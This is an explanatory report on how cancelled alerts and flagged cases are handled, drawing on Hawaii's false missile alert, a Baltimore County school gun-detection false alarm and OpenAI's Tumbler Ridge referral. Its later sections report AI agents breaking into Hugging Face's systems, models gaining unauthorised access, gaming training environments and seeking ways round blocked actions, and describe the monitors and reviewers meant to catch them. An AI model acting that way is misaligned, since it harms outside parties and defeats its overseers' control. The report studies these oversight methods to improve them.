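| 8:30 | They ring FEMA and get through on the second attempt |
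| 8:31 | A manager logs in and starts to create the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, radio and television |

The cancellation at 8:12 instructed broadcasting and telephone equipment to stop repeating the alert, but it did not remove the warning from anyone's phone or tell anyone that they were safe. An organisation whose software has a "cancel" button should find out whether the button stops further alerts, removes those already sent, or tells recipients that they are safe.

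Twenty of the 38 minutes passed before staff met to decide how to send a correction over the same channels as the alert. The meeting and the call to FEMA took another four minutes, and creating and sending the correction took 14. FEMA added little delay, because once someone there answered, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds on which category of message to use. A written procedure could have eliminated most of the first 20 minutes, and a prepared message could have eliminated most of the last 14.

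The agency had refined its drill checklist over months and finished the latest version on 5 January. KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert. But each standard drill ended when an officer sent the test message, so the staff never practised withdrawing an alert. The checklist contained no step for correcting a false alert, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), a senior FCC official's testimony to a Senate committee.

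A tabletop exercise with the cancellation inject would very likely have exposed the gap. The facilitator would have said, "The alert was false. What do you send, and how?" The staff would then have had to discuss, before any real alert, what they ended up discussing at 8:27 while the public waited. Neither Wiley nor McGinnis mentions such an exercise, and Wiley says the agency had not anticipated that it might issue a false alert.

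The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (April 2018), concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the long delay. The investigators had hindsight, but a second person's approval and a prepared correction are small precautions for a message that tells a whole state to take shelter.

### Safeguards for live drills

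The supervisor needs to know about the drill even if the players do not. Unannounced drills show how staff react when they are unprepared, and Wiley found that other emergency agencies use them in special circumstances but normally schedule drills in advance. After the false alert, Hawaii's agency decided that supervisors must have advance notice of every drill. The supervisor should confirm in writing who is taking part, because two supervisors in Hawaii talked at the start of a shift and came away with different ideas about who was included.

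Any drill message that sounds like a real emergency should also be recognizable as a drill. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that the FCC advised agencies to drop "this is not a drill" from practice messages. A listener can miss the word "exercise" at both the beginning and the end of a message, so every inject should also include it in its main sentence.

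McGinnis recommends practising in a closed test environment, such as FEMA's laboratory, where no message can reach the public. If staff have to use the live system, the test screens should look different from the live ones. Wiley found that other alerting software uses separate logins, colour coding or watermarks. A closed environment is safer, but it cannot show whether a hospital or a police force receives the message. An organisation therefore also needs occasional labelled tests over the real channel.

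For high-impact alerts, a second trained person should approve the text before it goes out. McGinnis argues that this would have prevented Hawaii's false alert, since the other officers knew it was an exercise. The check is especially important because nobody further along can stop a mistake. Most of Hawaii's broadcasters received the alert and passed it on within seconds, and neither they nor the phone companies had discretion to question it.

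A second approval delays the warning in a real attack, when minutes matter. Hawaii's agency accepted this delay and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. With three officers on duty, the delay should be only seconds. An organisation with one person on duty at night would have to arrange for a second to approve by telephone, and rehearse that call too.

The risk also depends on the number of drills. Suppose each drill independently has a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of setting off a false alert. Six drills every eight days make about 274 a year, and the formula used for the CONCERN sessions gives a 24 per cent chance of at least one false alert in that year. With one drill a month, the chance is about 1 per cent.

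Fewer drills mean less practice, but adding a second approver could reduce the risk while keeping most of the drills. If the approver catches nine out of ten mistakes, the risk at 274 drills a year falls from 24 per cent to just under 3 per cent. This assumes that the approver judges independently. Two people who have heard the same confusing recording may well make the same mistake, so the approver should check with the supervisor or ring the supposed source of the warning back on a known number.

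Finally, the organisation should write the correction before the drill and be ready to send it over every channel that could carry the alert. Hawaii's agency now has a template for corrections. McGinnis also recommends extra lines of communication, because incoming calls from the public may prevent staff from calling out. Each drill should end with someone sending a practice correction, so that staff rehearse cancelling an alert as well as sending one.

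## A cancelled gun alert at a Baltimore County school

A cancellation can go out promptly and still fail to stop the response to an alert. On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps. Safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, whereas Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to correct its missile warning. But the principal, who had also received the alert, missed the cancellation and reported the alert to a police officer. Police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, drew their guns and handcuffed Allen.

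### Who receives an alert

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, makes the software, which searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. The county's school district introduced it in 2023 and had it running in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The three-year contract costs $2.6 million, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

Two groups of people review the flags. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff first look at anything the software scores above a set threshold. They forward possible guns to the district's Department of School Safety, where trained staff either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) adds that other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for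 awareness purposes".

The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police department. The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant decided how to respond. If all three were among the 15, the other 12 received a picture of a possible gun at a school but had no part in the decision.

### From cancellation to handcuffs

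| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The three reviewers examine the images, see no threat and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The district published all these times except the 7:21 dispatch, which comes from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

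The four boys were waiting for a ride home after football practice. Allen told The Banner that he had finished his crisps and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police came. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the lawsuit's account, in which eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. After they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

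Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that the incident could have ended much worse if Allen had panicked and run, or if a nearby car had backfired.

### How the principal missed the message

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system. According to The Banner's detailed account of the office's report, the principal missed the cancellation. She had received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that a user who zoomed in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation.

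The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. It is unclear whether she tried the safety staff before or after contacting the school's police officer. If she tried them first, the route the district wants principals to use failed that evening, and she fell back on one that worked.

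The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation. That would mean she knew about it, which contradicts her statement to the investigators. According to Matthews, the lawsuit alleges that she failed to acknowledge the notice, which could be true even if she had not seen it.

### People who were not on the list

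Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. Even if that is true, by 7:17 the principal had told someone who was not on the list of recipients. The lawsuit alleges that she sent the school's police officer a screenshot of Allen and that he forwarded it to the police. Cancelling the alert would not have changed the screenshot. According to the lawsuit, the officers who drove to Kenwood had not seen the cancellation.

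The message also seems to have become more definite as people passed it along. Omnilert's alert concerned an object that might be a gun. According to the district, the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Anyone who passes on an alert should normally pass on its cancellation too, but the principal at Kenwood did not know the alert had been cancelled. The people after her in the chain needed to check with the source. At any time between 7:17 and 7:21, the precinct could have called the Department of School Safety and learned that reviewers had dismissed the alert more than ten minutes earlier. The police could also have asked within their own department, since one of their sergeants had helped to cancel it.

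This kind of check need not delay the response to a real gun. Officers can set off while a dispatcher calls the safety office, and the dispatcher can then recall them or radio them that reviewers saw no weapon.

The district also says the school's officer called the precinct because the alert reached him after school hours. During the day, an officer at the school could have walked out to the picnic tables and looked, but that evening the case went to officers who did not know the students and had not seen the scene themselves. An organisation that rehearses only its daytime route would miss this problem.

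### Why a recipient without a task is a risk

A reviewer has to record a decision, so she has a reason to check the alert's current status, and her colleagues will notice if she does not respond. The system did not depend on a response from the principal, so nobody had a reason to find out whether she had understood that the case was closed. According to the lawsuit, she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation.

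But she was responsible for the students in the picture, and she could reach a police officer directly. A principal who sees what looks like a gun and believes the case is still open is likely to act, even if her copy of the alert is labelled "for awareness".

She would also have had little practice with real threats. Engel says the county gets 12 false alarms a day. Spread evenly over 165 schools, that is about one per school every two weeks. The Inspector General found that fewer than 1 per cent of alerts required police, so a principal could expect to wait nearly four years for one that did at her school. Almost every alert she saw in that time would be cancelled, so the cancellation is the message that most needs to be easy to read.

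Even very careful recipients will occasionally make this mistake if there are enough of them. Suppose the district has cancelled 4,000 alerts (the real total is in the thousands) and each went to 15 people. That gives 60,000 chances for somebody to miss a cancellation and ring the police. If the probability is one in 60,000 each time, and the chances are independent, the formula used for the CONCERN sessions gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistaken call. With five recipients per alert, there would be 20,000 chances and the probability would fall to 28 per cent. This calculation assumes that all recipients are equally likely to make the mistake, but they are not. Removing ten police officers from the list would not have stopped the principal, who had a strong reason to worry and a second route to the police. An organisation shortening its list should look first at people in her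 position.

One remedy is to hold back the awareness copies until the reviewers have decided. The principal would then have received nothing on 20 October, because the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. But she would also learn of a real gun two minutes later than she does now. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gunman at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in January 2025, so a shooting could be over before she was warned.

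A district that judges this delay too dangerous could give the principal a task instead. The alert could include instructions to move students indoors and, if she has information about the object, to call one named person who is on duty whenever the cameras are running. If the alert was cancelled, she would have to confirm that she had read the cancellation, and a safety manager would call anyone who had not confirmed within five minutes. This would add work for the safety office, which would have to track 180 confirmations a day if there were 12 alerts with 15 recipients each.

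### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's report, published in November 2025, gives an idea of how much the reviewers filter out. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring dismissed 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required police. On these figures, 2,500 flagged objects would produce 100 alerts for the district, of which fewer than one would require police.

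The lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that over 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a realistic toy gun may not need police but may still be worth showing to a reviewer. Even so, only a very small share of alerts involve real firearms, so the arrangement depends on cancellations working.

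The investigators found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to something extending slightly beyond his fingers, not just to the crisp bag. They found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not factor in race or gender.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects this. Allen is Black, and Davis told The Banner that he doubts the technology works fairly on people with dark skin. Software that does not take race as an input can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, for instance if its cameras capture dark skin poorly in low light. Comparing false alarm rates between groups of students would provide better evidence than describing the inputs. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Findings about the software cannot settle that question because it concerns the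 principal's decision.

The report was more critical of the handoff. According to WMAR-2 News, it found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, which could create dangerous situations. Matthews adds that the schools' procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible active threats.

The Inspector General made three recommendations:

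- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- The district should hold biannual training on alert procedures for its executive staff and the county police.

The app could help a lot because it can show an alert's current status whenever someone opens it. But it must keep the word "cancelled" on the screen when the user enlarges the picture, or a worried principal could miss it in the same way. Joint training also makes sense because the failure crossed from one organisation to another. The first recommendation is the vaguest, and the number of recipients matters less than what each of them can do with an alert.

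The district had to reply in writing by 9 January 2026. When the report came out, the district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

### Did the system work?

Omnilert and the district maintained from the start that the system had worked as intended. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the company says its system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program had done what it was supposed to do. According to Government Technology, she also rejected a comprehensive evaluation, suggesting that her staff reviewed the system regularly.

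Omnilert said the lighting in the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who says the police showed him the image, disagreed, telling The Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

County council members Jones and Izzy Patoka called for a review. Jones said that when something goes badly wrong there are usually "multiple failure points". Five days later, after school and police officials had gone through the incident with him, he praised both organisations and said they had shown him cases where the system had helped prevent harm. He and the officials agreed that staff should be retrained every year.

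The defence is partly fair. The software is meant to flag doubtful objects, and the reviewers dismissed this one quickly and correctly. But the design also included the list of recipients and the text messages, both of which the Inspector General wanted the district to reconsider. A system that works as designed can still send armed police to a child with a bag of crisps if its designers have not considered what the other recipients might do.

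Omnilert came closer to identifying the problem in November 2026, when it apologised to the four students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The students are asking for damages and a court order that would stop the district from using Omnilert until it has better procedures and training.

### Training before the launch

The district told investigators that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before it activated Omnilert. The Inspector General could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. According to the report, there were only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training, though staff could take an internal course online.

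Neither the district's October 2025 statement nor The Banner's account of the investigation mentions a rehearsal in which principals or police received an alert and then a cancellation. The district already held scenario-based safety training every year. After the incident, it promised to add reminders about Omnilert to that training, which suggests that the scenarios had not covered Omnilert adequately. The evidence does not rule out an unrecorded exercise, but if one took place, it did not fix the fault.

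The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year state study of ways to detect deadly weapons in schools and report them rapidly to the police. The study may also overlook how schools withdraw such reports, and Kenwood is a reason to include that.

### A drill for cancelled alerts

A tabletop exercise before the launch could have revealed part of the problem. A facilitator would have shown a principal the picture and asked whom she would call at 7:15 p.m. If she named the school's police officer, the district would have learned that principals had a second route to the police. But the exercise would not have shown that people miss a cancellation while they study a picture, because everyone hears the facilitator read it aloud. To find that out, the district needed to send messages to real phones.

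The drill below would test both the messages and the route to the police.

| Step | What the organisers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Send a staged picture to the usual recipients at 7 p.m. | When each person opens it |
| Cancellation | Have safety staff cancel the alert after two minutes | The share of recipients who confirm the cancellation within five minutes |
| Late reader | Ask some principals to open the original alert ten minutes later and enlarge the picture | The share who can say that the alert is no longer active |
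| Unanswered call | Tell safety staff to ignore a principal's first call | Whom she rings next, and how long she takes to reach someone who knows the status |
| Second route | Have one principal send a screenshot to the school's police officer | Whether he checks the status before passing it on |
| Dispatch | Have an officer at a practice desk take his report | Whether the desk checks with the safety office, and how long a recall takes to reach every officer named in the response |

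No police car should move during the drill, and the practice desk should have its own telephone number. Supervisors and dispatchers need advance notice. The organisers should print "EXERCISE" across the staged picture, because a screenshot may leave out a warning in the text around it.

The district should not launch the system if any participant treats the cancelled alert as active and the next person fails to catch the mistake. The organisers should tell participants that a principal who misses the message during practice has done nothing shameful, because otherwise they may hide their confusion.

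A small drill may not reveal the problem, because most people will read the cancellation. If one principal in 20 would miss it, a drill with 20 principals has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one who would. With 60 principals, the chance is 95 per cent. The late-reader step takes a few minutes on a phone, so the district could run it with the principals of all 165 schools.

### A clarinet in Florida

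The Kenwood reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but other people still acted on it. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the human review itself seems to have failed. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes how software from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Analysts at the company's monitoring centre are supposed to confirm each alert before they notify a school or the police, but the school went into lockdown and police responded. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about pretending to have a weapon, so the student may have been holding the clarinet like one.

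To expose this fault, the company would need to test its analysts with pictures of students carrying instruments, umbrellas and toy guns, mixed with a few of real firearms, and count both false alarms and missed firearms. It should give them no more time than they have with a live alert. A drill on cancellations would not have exposed the fault, because the alert had not been cancelled.

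## AI companies' review of flagged users and flagged AI agents

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's user carried out a fatal shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

AI companies also flag the behaviour of their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing research code, with little supervision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly collects about 100,000 such flags a week, and people read about 50 of them. Software selects the cases they see, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to decide what one troubling case meant.

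### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary (2026), the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so the case did not meet the threshold for referral.

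Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026) gives the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also reports that OpenAI had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

A case must pass both parts of this test. If a user writes seriously about harming people but mentions no date, a strict reviewer may find the risk credible but not imminent. Outsiders could not check whether that happened here. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government when Solomon received the letter.

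The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary says that OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but that it discovered the user's second account after the user's name became public. A ban without a referral is therefore a risky compromise, because the company can no longer monitor the person it was worried about and the police do not know about them.

### What OpenAI changed

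O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

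If the looser criteria were in force before February, OpenAI's files already held a closed case that met them. O'Leary does not mention a search of old cases. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck the cases it recently decided not to refer, because some of those people may still be dangerous. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

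OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current review process. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The wording of this threshold has hardly changed, but reviewers now need less explicit evidence to meet it.

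The company also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. Solomon told BetaKit at the time that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals, or how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI has promised a first safety report with anonymised examples in early 2027, and an update every six months.

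For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Reviewers can usually confirm that an image is illegal by looking at it, but a referral about violence depends on predicting what somebody will do, which is much harder to check.

The April post says users can appeal a ban. It does not say whether OpenAI tells the police when it drops a suspicion it has already reported to them. If OpenAI doesn't, officers could act on a referral the company no longer believes, much as police in Baltimore County responded to a gun alert that reviewers had cancelled.

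### British Columbia's lawsuit

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. More than 30 victims' families and survivors have brought separate cases.

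Citing reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and whistleblowers, the province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police in June 2025 and that the company's leaders did not act on the warning. In an earlier statement, the province's attorney general, Sharma (2026), referred to "explicit, flagged threats". OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold. The conversations themselves will matter a great deal in deciding between the two accounts.

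The accounts also point to different faults. If the reviewers applied the threshold and found that the case did not meet it, the criteria were probably too narrow. If they recommended a referral and their superiors overruled them, the fault lay in the escalation, and new criteria for reviewers would not fix it.

### The case against a lower threshold

A lower threshold would send more harmless people's conversations to the police. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects OpenAI's changes to increase the number of users it wrongly flags. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he compares the changes to automated searches for child abuse images, which have flagged parents who photographed their child in the bath, and to no-fly lists that innocent people struggled to get off.

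In a hypothetical example, reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and five of the users would go on to commit serious violence.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous users referred | 60% | 80% |
| Share of harmless users referred | 1% | 5% |
| Dangerous users referred | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold identifies one more dangerous user but also refers 400 more harmless users to the police. Some people would accept this to prevent a shooting. But a visit from armed officers can go badly, and the extra referrals take up time the police need for the four real cases. People with violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

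The software's accuracy matters for the same reason. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after replying and give any flag a priority for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on one model this method caught 94 per cent of the high-priority conversations found by a more expensive classifier, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Because high-priority conversations are rare, most flags could still be false alarms.

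### Rehearsing a threshold

A company can test its referral threshold before the software goes live by having reviewers independently decide whether to refer the user in each of the same written cases. The cases should include fiction, jokes, angry talk and real warning signs. Some should also appear in a near-identical version that leaves out the date or the target, to show which missing detail stops reviewers from referring the user.

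The organisers then measure how far the reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 cases.

| | Reviewer B refers | Reviewer B does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A refers** | 6 | 4 |
| **Reviewer A does not refer** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 90 cases out of 100, which sounds reassuring. But both reject most cases, so they would agree often even if they picked their referrals at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

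kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

1. Reviewer A refers 10 per cent of cases and reviewer B refers 12 per cent.
2. By chance, both would refer 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2 per cent of cases.
3. By chance, both would reject 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2 per cent.
4. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 80.4 per cent.
5. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49.

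A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.49, whether a user is referred to the police depends heavily on which reviewer gets the case. Of the 16 users whom at least one reviewer would refer, both would refer only six. The estimate is also rough, since with 100 cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Kappa measures only how consistently reviewers decide, and they can be consistently wrong. If OpenAI's account of what happened in June 2025 is right, its reviewers may all have read the threshold the same way. To check whether its threshold is too narrow, the company should also give the cases to police officers and behavioural specialists who have not seen its criteria, and ask which users they would want to hear about. If the specialists would refer a case that every reviewer rejects, that is a reason to look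 at the threshold's wording.

The ten disputed cases should then go up the real escalation path, to the people who would decide a live case and at the hours when they would have to decide it. Observers record who made the final decision, how long it took and whether anyone overruled the reviewers. In one case, the facilitator could ask a senior manager to reject a referral the reviewers recommended, to see whether the manager has to give a reason and whether the reviewers can take the case further. If British Columbia's allegation is true, this step would have been the most useful.

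The exercise should finish with a clearly labelled mock referral to the police contact. The user's location might be uncertain, so the reviewer has to work out which police force to call. The officer might ask for the full conversation, and the reviewer would need to know whether the company may share it. An hour later, the company learns that the user was writing a play and has to withdraw the referral from everyone who received it.

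Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April post describes an exercise like this, although the company may have held one privately. O'Leary did commit OpenAI to periodically reassessing the thresholds its automated systems use. That would test which accounts the software flags, but not how people handle those accounts.

### Judging the decision afterwards

Taylor (2026) reports in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* that, after meeting OpenAI's safety team in February, Solomon said that "of course a failure" had occurred. He may be right, but by then everyone knew what the user had done. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has the same weakness, because it also came after the shooting.

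A fairer test would hide the outcome from reviewers. The company could take the file as reviewers saw it in June 2025, change the identifying details, and mix it with 50 other accounts that its software flagged for similar reasons. New reviewers would judge all 51. If most of them refer the Tumbler Ridge file to the police and few of the others, the original decision was poor on the evidence available at the time. If they also refer 30 of the others, the file did not stand out much, and a threshold low enough to catch it would have meant referring many more people to the police.

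The case is now so well known that some reviewers would recognise it even in disguise. This is a good reason to run such tests before a disaster, while nobody knows how the cases will end. Reviewers also need protection when a referral leads to nothing. It may still have been right when they made it, and a company that counts every such case against them will teach them to refer less.

### One flag in 2,000

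The figures for Anthropic's agents come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The report uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research, including its review and major decisions, to AI agents. That differs from software handing a single flagged case to a person, but the report's evidence on human review is directly relevant to such cases.

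Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, which says that people review about 50 transcripts a week after software filters and summarises the flags. They also cite Anthropic's September article on the pace of AI development, which says that monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. At roughly 100,000 flags a week, that rate implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

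Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on that platform at any one time in August. Software screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Most protection therefore comes from software that needs no human reviewer. But an agent whose action is blocked may look for another way to do the same thing.

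Reading all 100,000 transcripts is impractical. At ten minutes each, they would occupy more than 400 full-time reviewers, and most of the flags are probably harmless. But because people read only 50 flags, or one in 2,000, whether they see the serious ones depends almost entirely on how the software selects those 50. If 20 of the week's flags were serious and the software selected at random, there would be a 1 per cent chance that a person saw even one of them.

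A good filter would do far better than that, but someone has to check it. One way is to have people read a random sample of the flags it discards. If they read ten a week for a year and none of the 520 turned out to be serious, there could still be about 570 serious flags among those discarded every week. Random checks can expose a very bad filter, but they cannot show that a filter is good enough to catch rare, dangerous behaviour.

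Planted cases are a better test. Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, into agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US clinical laboratories already have to take a similar test, in which they process samples without knowing the results the regulator has on file. The company should also record the stage at which each undetected flaw got through. If the monitor missed it, the developers need to improve the monitor. If the filter discarded it, the ranking is wrong. If a person read it and dismissed it, the reviewers need clearer criteria or more time.

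The summaries need a separate test, because a reviewer who reads one sees only what the software selected. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Organisers could give half the reviewers the summary and half the full transcript of the same planted case, then compare how many in each group catch the flaw.

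According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo has planted failures in real agents' work to test automated monitors at both companies, but Apollo knows of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### From the reviewer to the research team

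When a reviewer confirms a flag on an agent, the originating team is the group of researchers running it. They know what the agent was supposed to do and can usually stop it, but they may also want it to finish its task.

This last step can take hours. Pistillo and colleagues report that in an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another 2.5 hours. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor or a shorter queue would have made little difference. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the companies' documents that a reviewer should either dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes. In a drill, the organisers could give the reviewer a planted flag at night and see whether she has the authority to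 stop the run, and if not, how long it takes to reach someone who does.

Anthropic's reviews of past transcripts are much slower. The company says they almost always happen within a week, or within a few days for newly deployed models. That is fast enough to learn about a pattern of bad behaviour, but too slow to interrupt an agent. A sudden surge would lengthen the delay, as one did for Waymo's remote staff. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, people reading 50 a week would need almost two years to get through them.

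Wrongly dismissing a flag can also do lasting damage. AI companies train models on sets of automatically scored tasks, called environments, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring has a loophole. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

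In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after somebody had fixed it. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects reviewers to work more closely with the environments' owners.

Working more closely with the owners should help, since an owner can explain a strange result in minutes. But the owner also has a reason to call the flag a false alarm, because removing the environment delays the project. The owner should therefore supply evidence, and a reviewer from outside the team should make the decision. Anthropic could practise this with 80 real environments it has already collected for an experiment, all of which models had exploited or could exploit. It could mix these with 80 sound ones, give them to reviewers without labels, and count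 how many flawed environments the reviewers wrongly cleared, with and without an owner defending them.

The research team should hear about confirmed flags immediately and get a weekly count of the rest, which would show whether one project keeps producing them. If the team is notified of every flag, it will soon ignore them. Each message should go to a named person through a channel that the flagged agent cannot read or change.

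Sometimes the originating team works for another company. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic opened a test version of a service that looks for misuse across a business customer's conversations. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's own security staff read the flagged transcripts and report back, because Anthropic cannot see the content. This protects confidential data but makes Anthropic depend on a reviewer it does not employ. Before relying on the service, the two companies should send a labelled test case on a Friday evening and see how long the reply takes.

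### July 2026: the victim raises the alarm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the first three events in the table, and Anthropic reported the last two.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
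| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| Later in July | OpenAI's disclosure prompts Anthropic to investigate its own models |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems |

OpenAI identified the agents as its own a week after the attack ended and four days after the public disclosure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, stresses that Hugging Face had by then already gone public and reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face had no reason to call OpenAI, because it did not know whose agents they were.

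Anthropic also learned of its incidents late, because it looked for them only after reading about another company's incident. It says its monitoring had mostly overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

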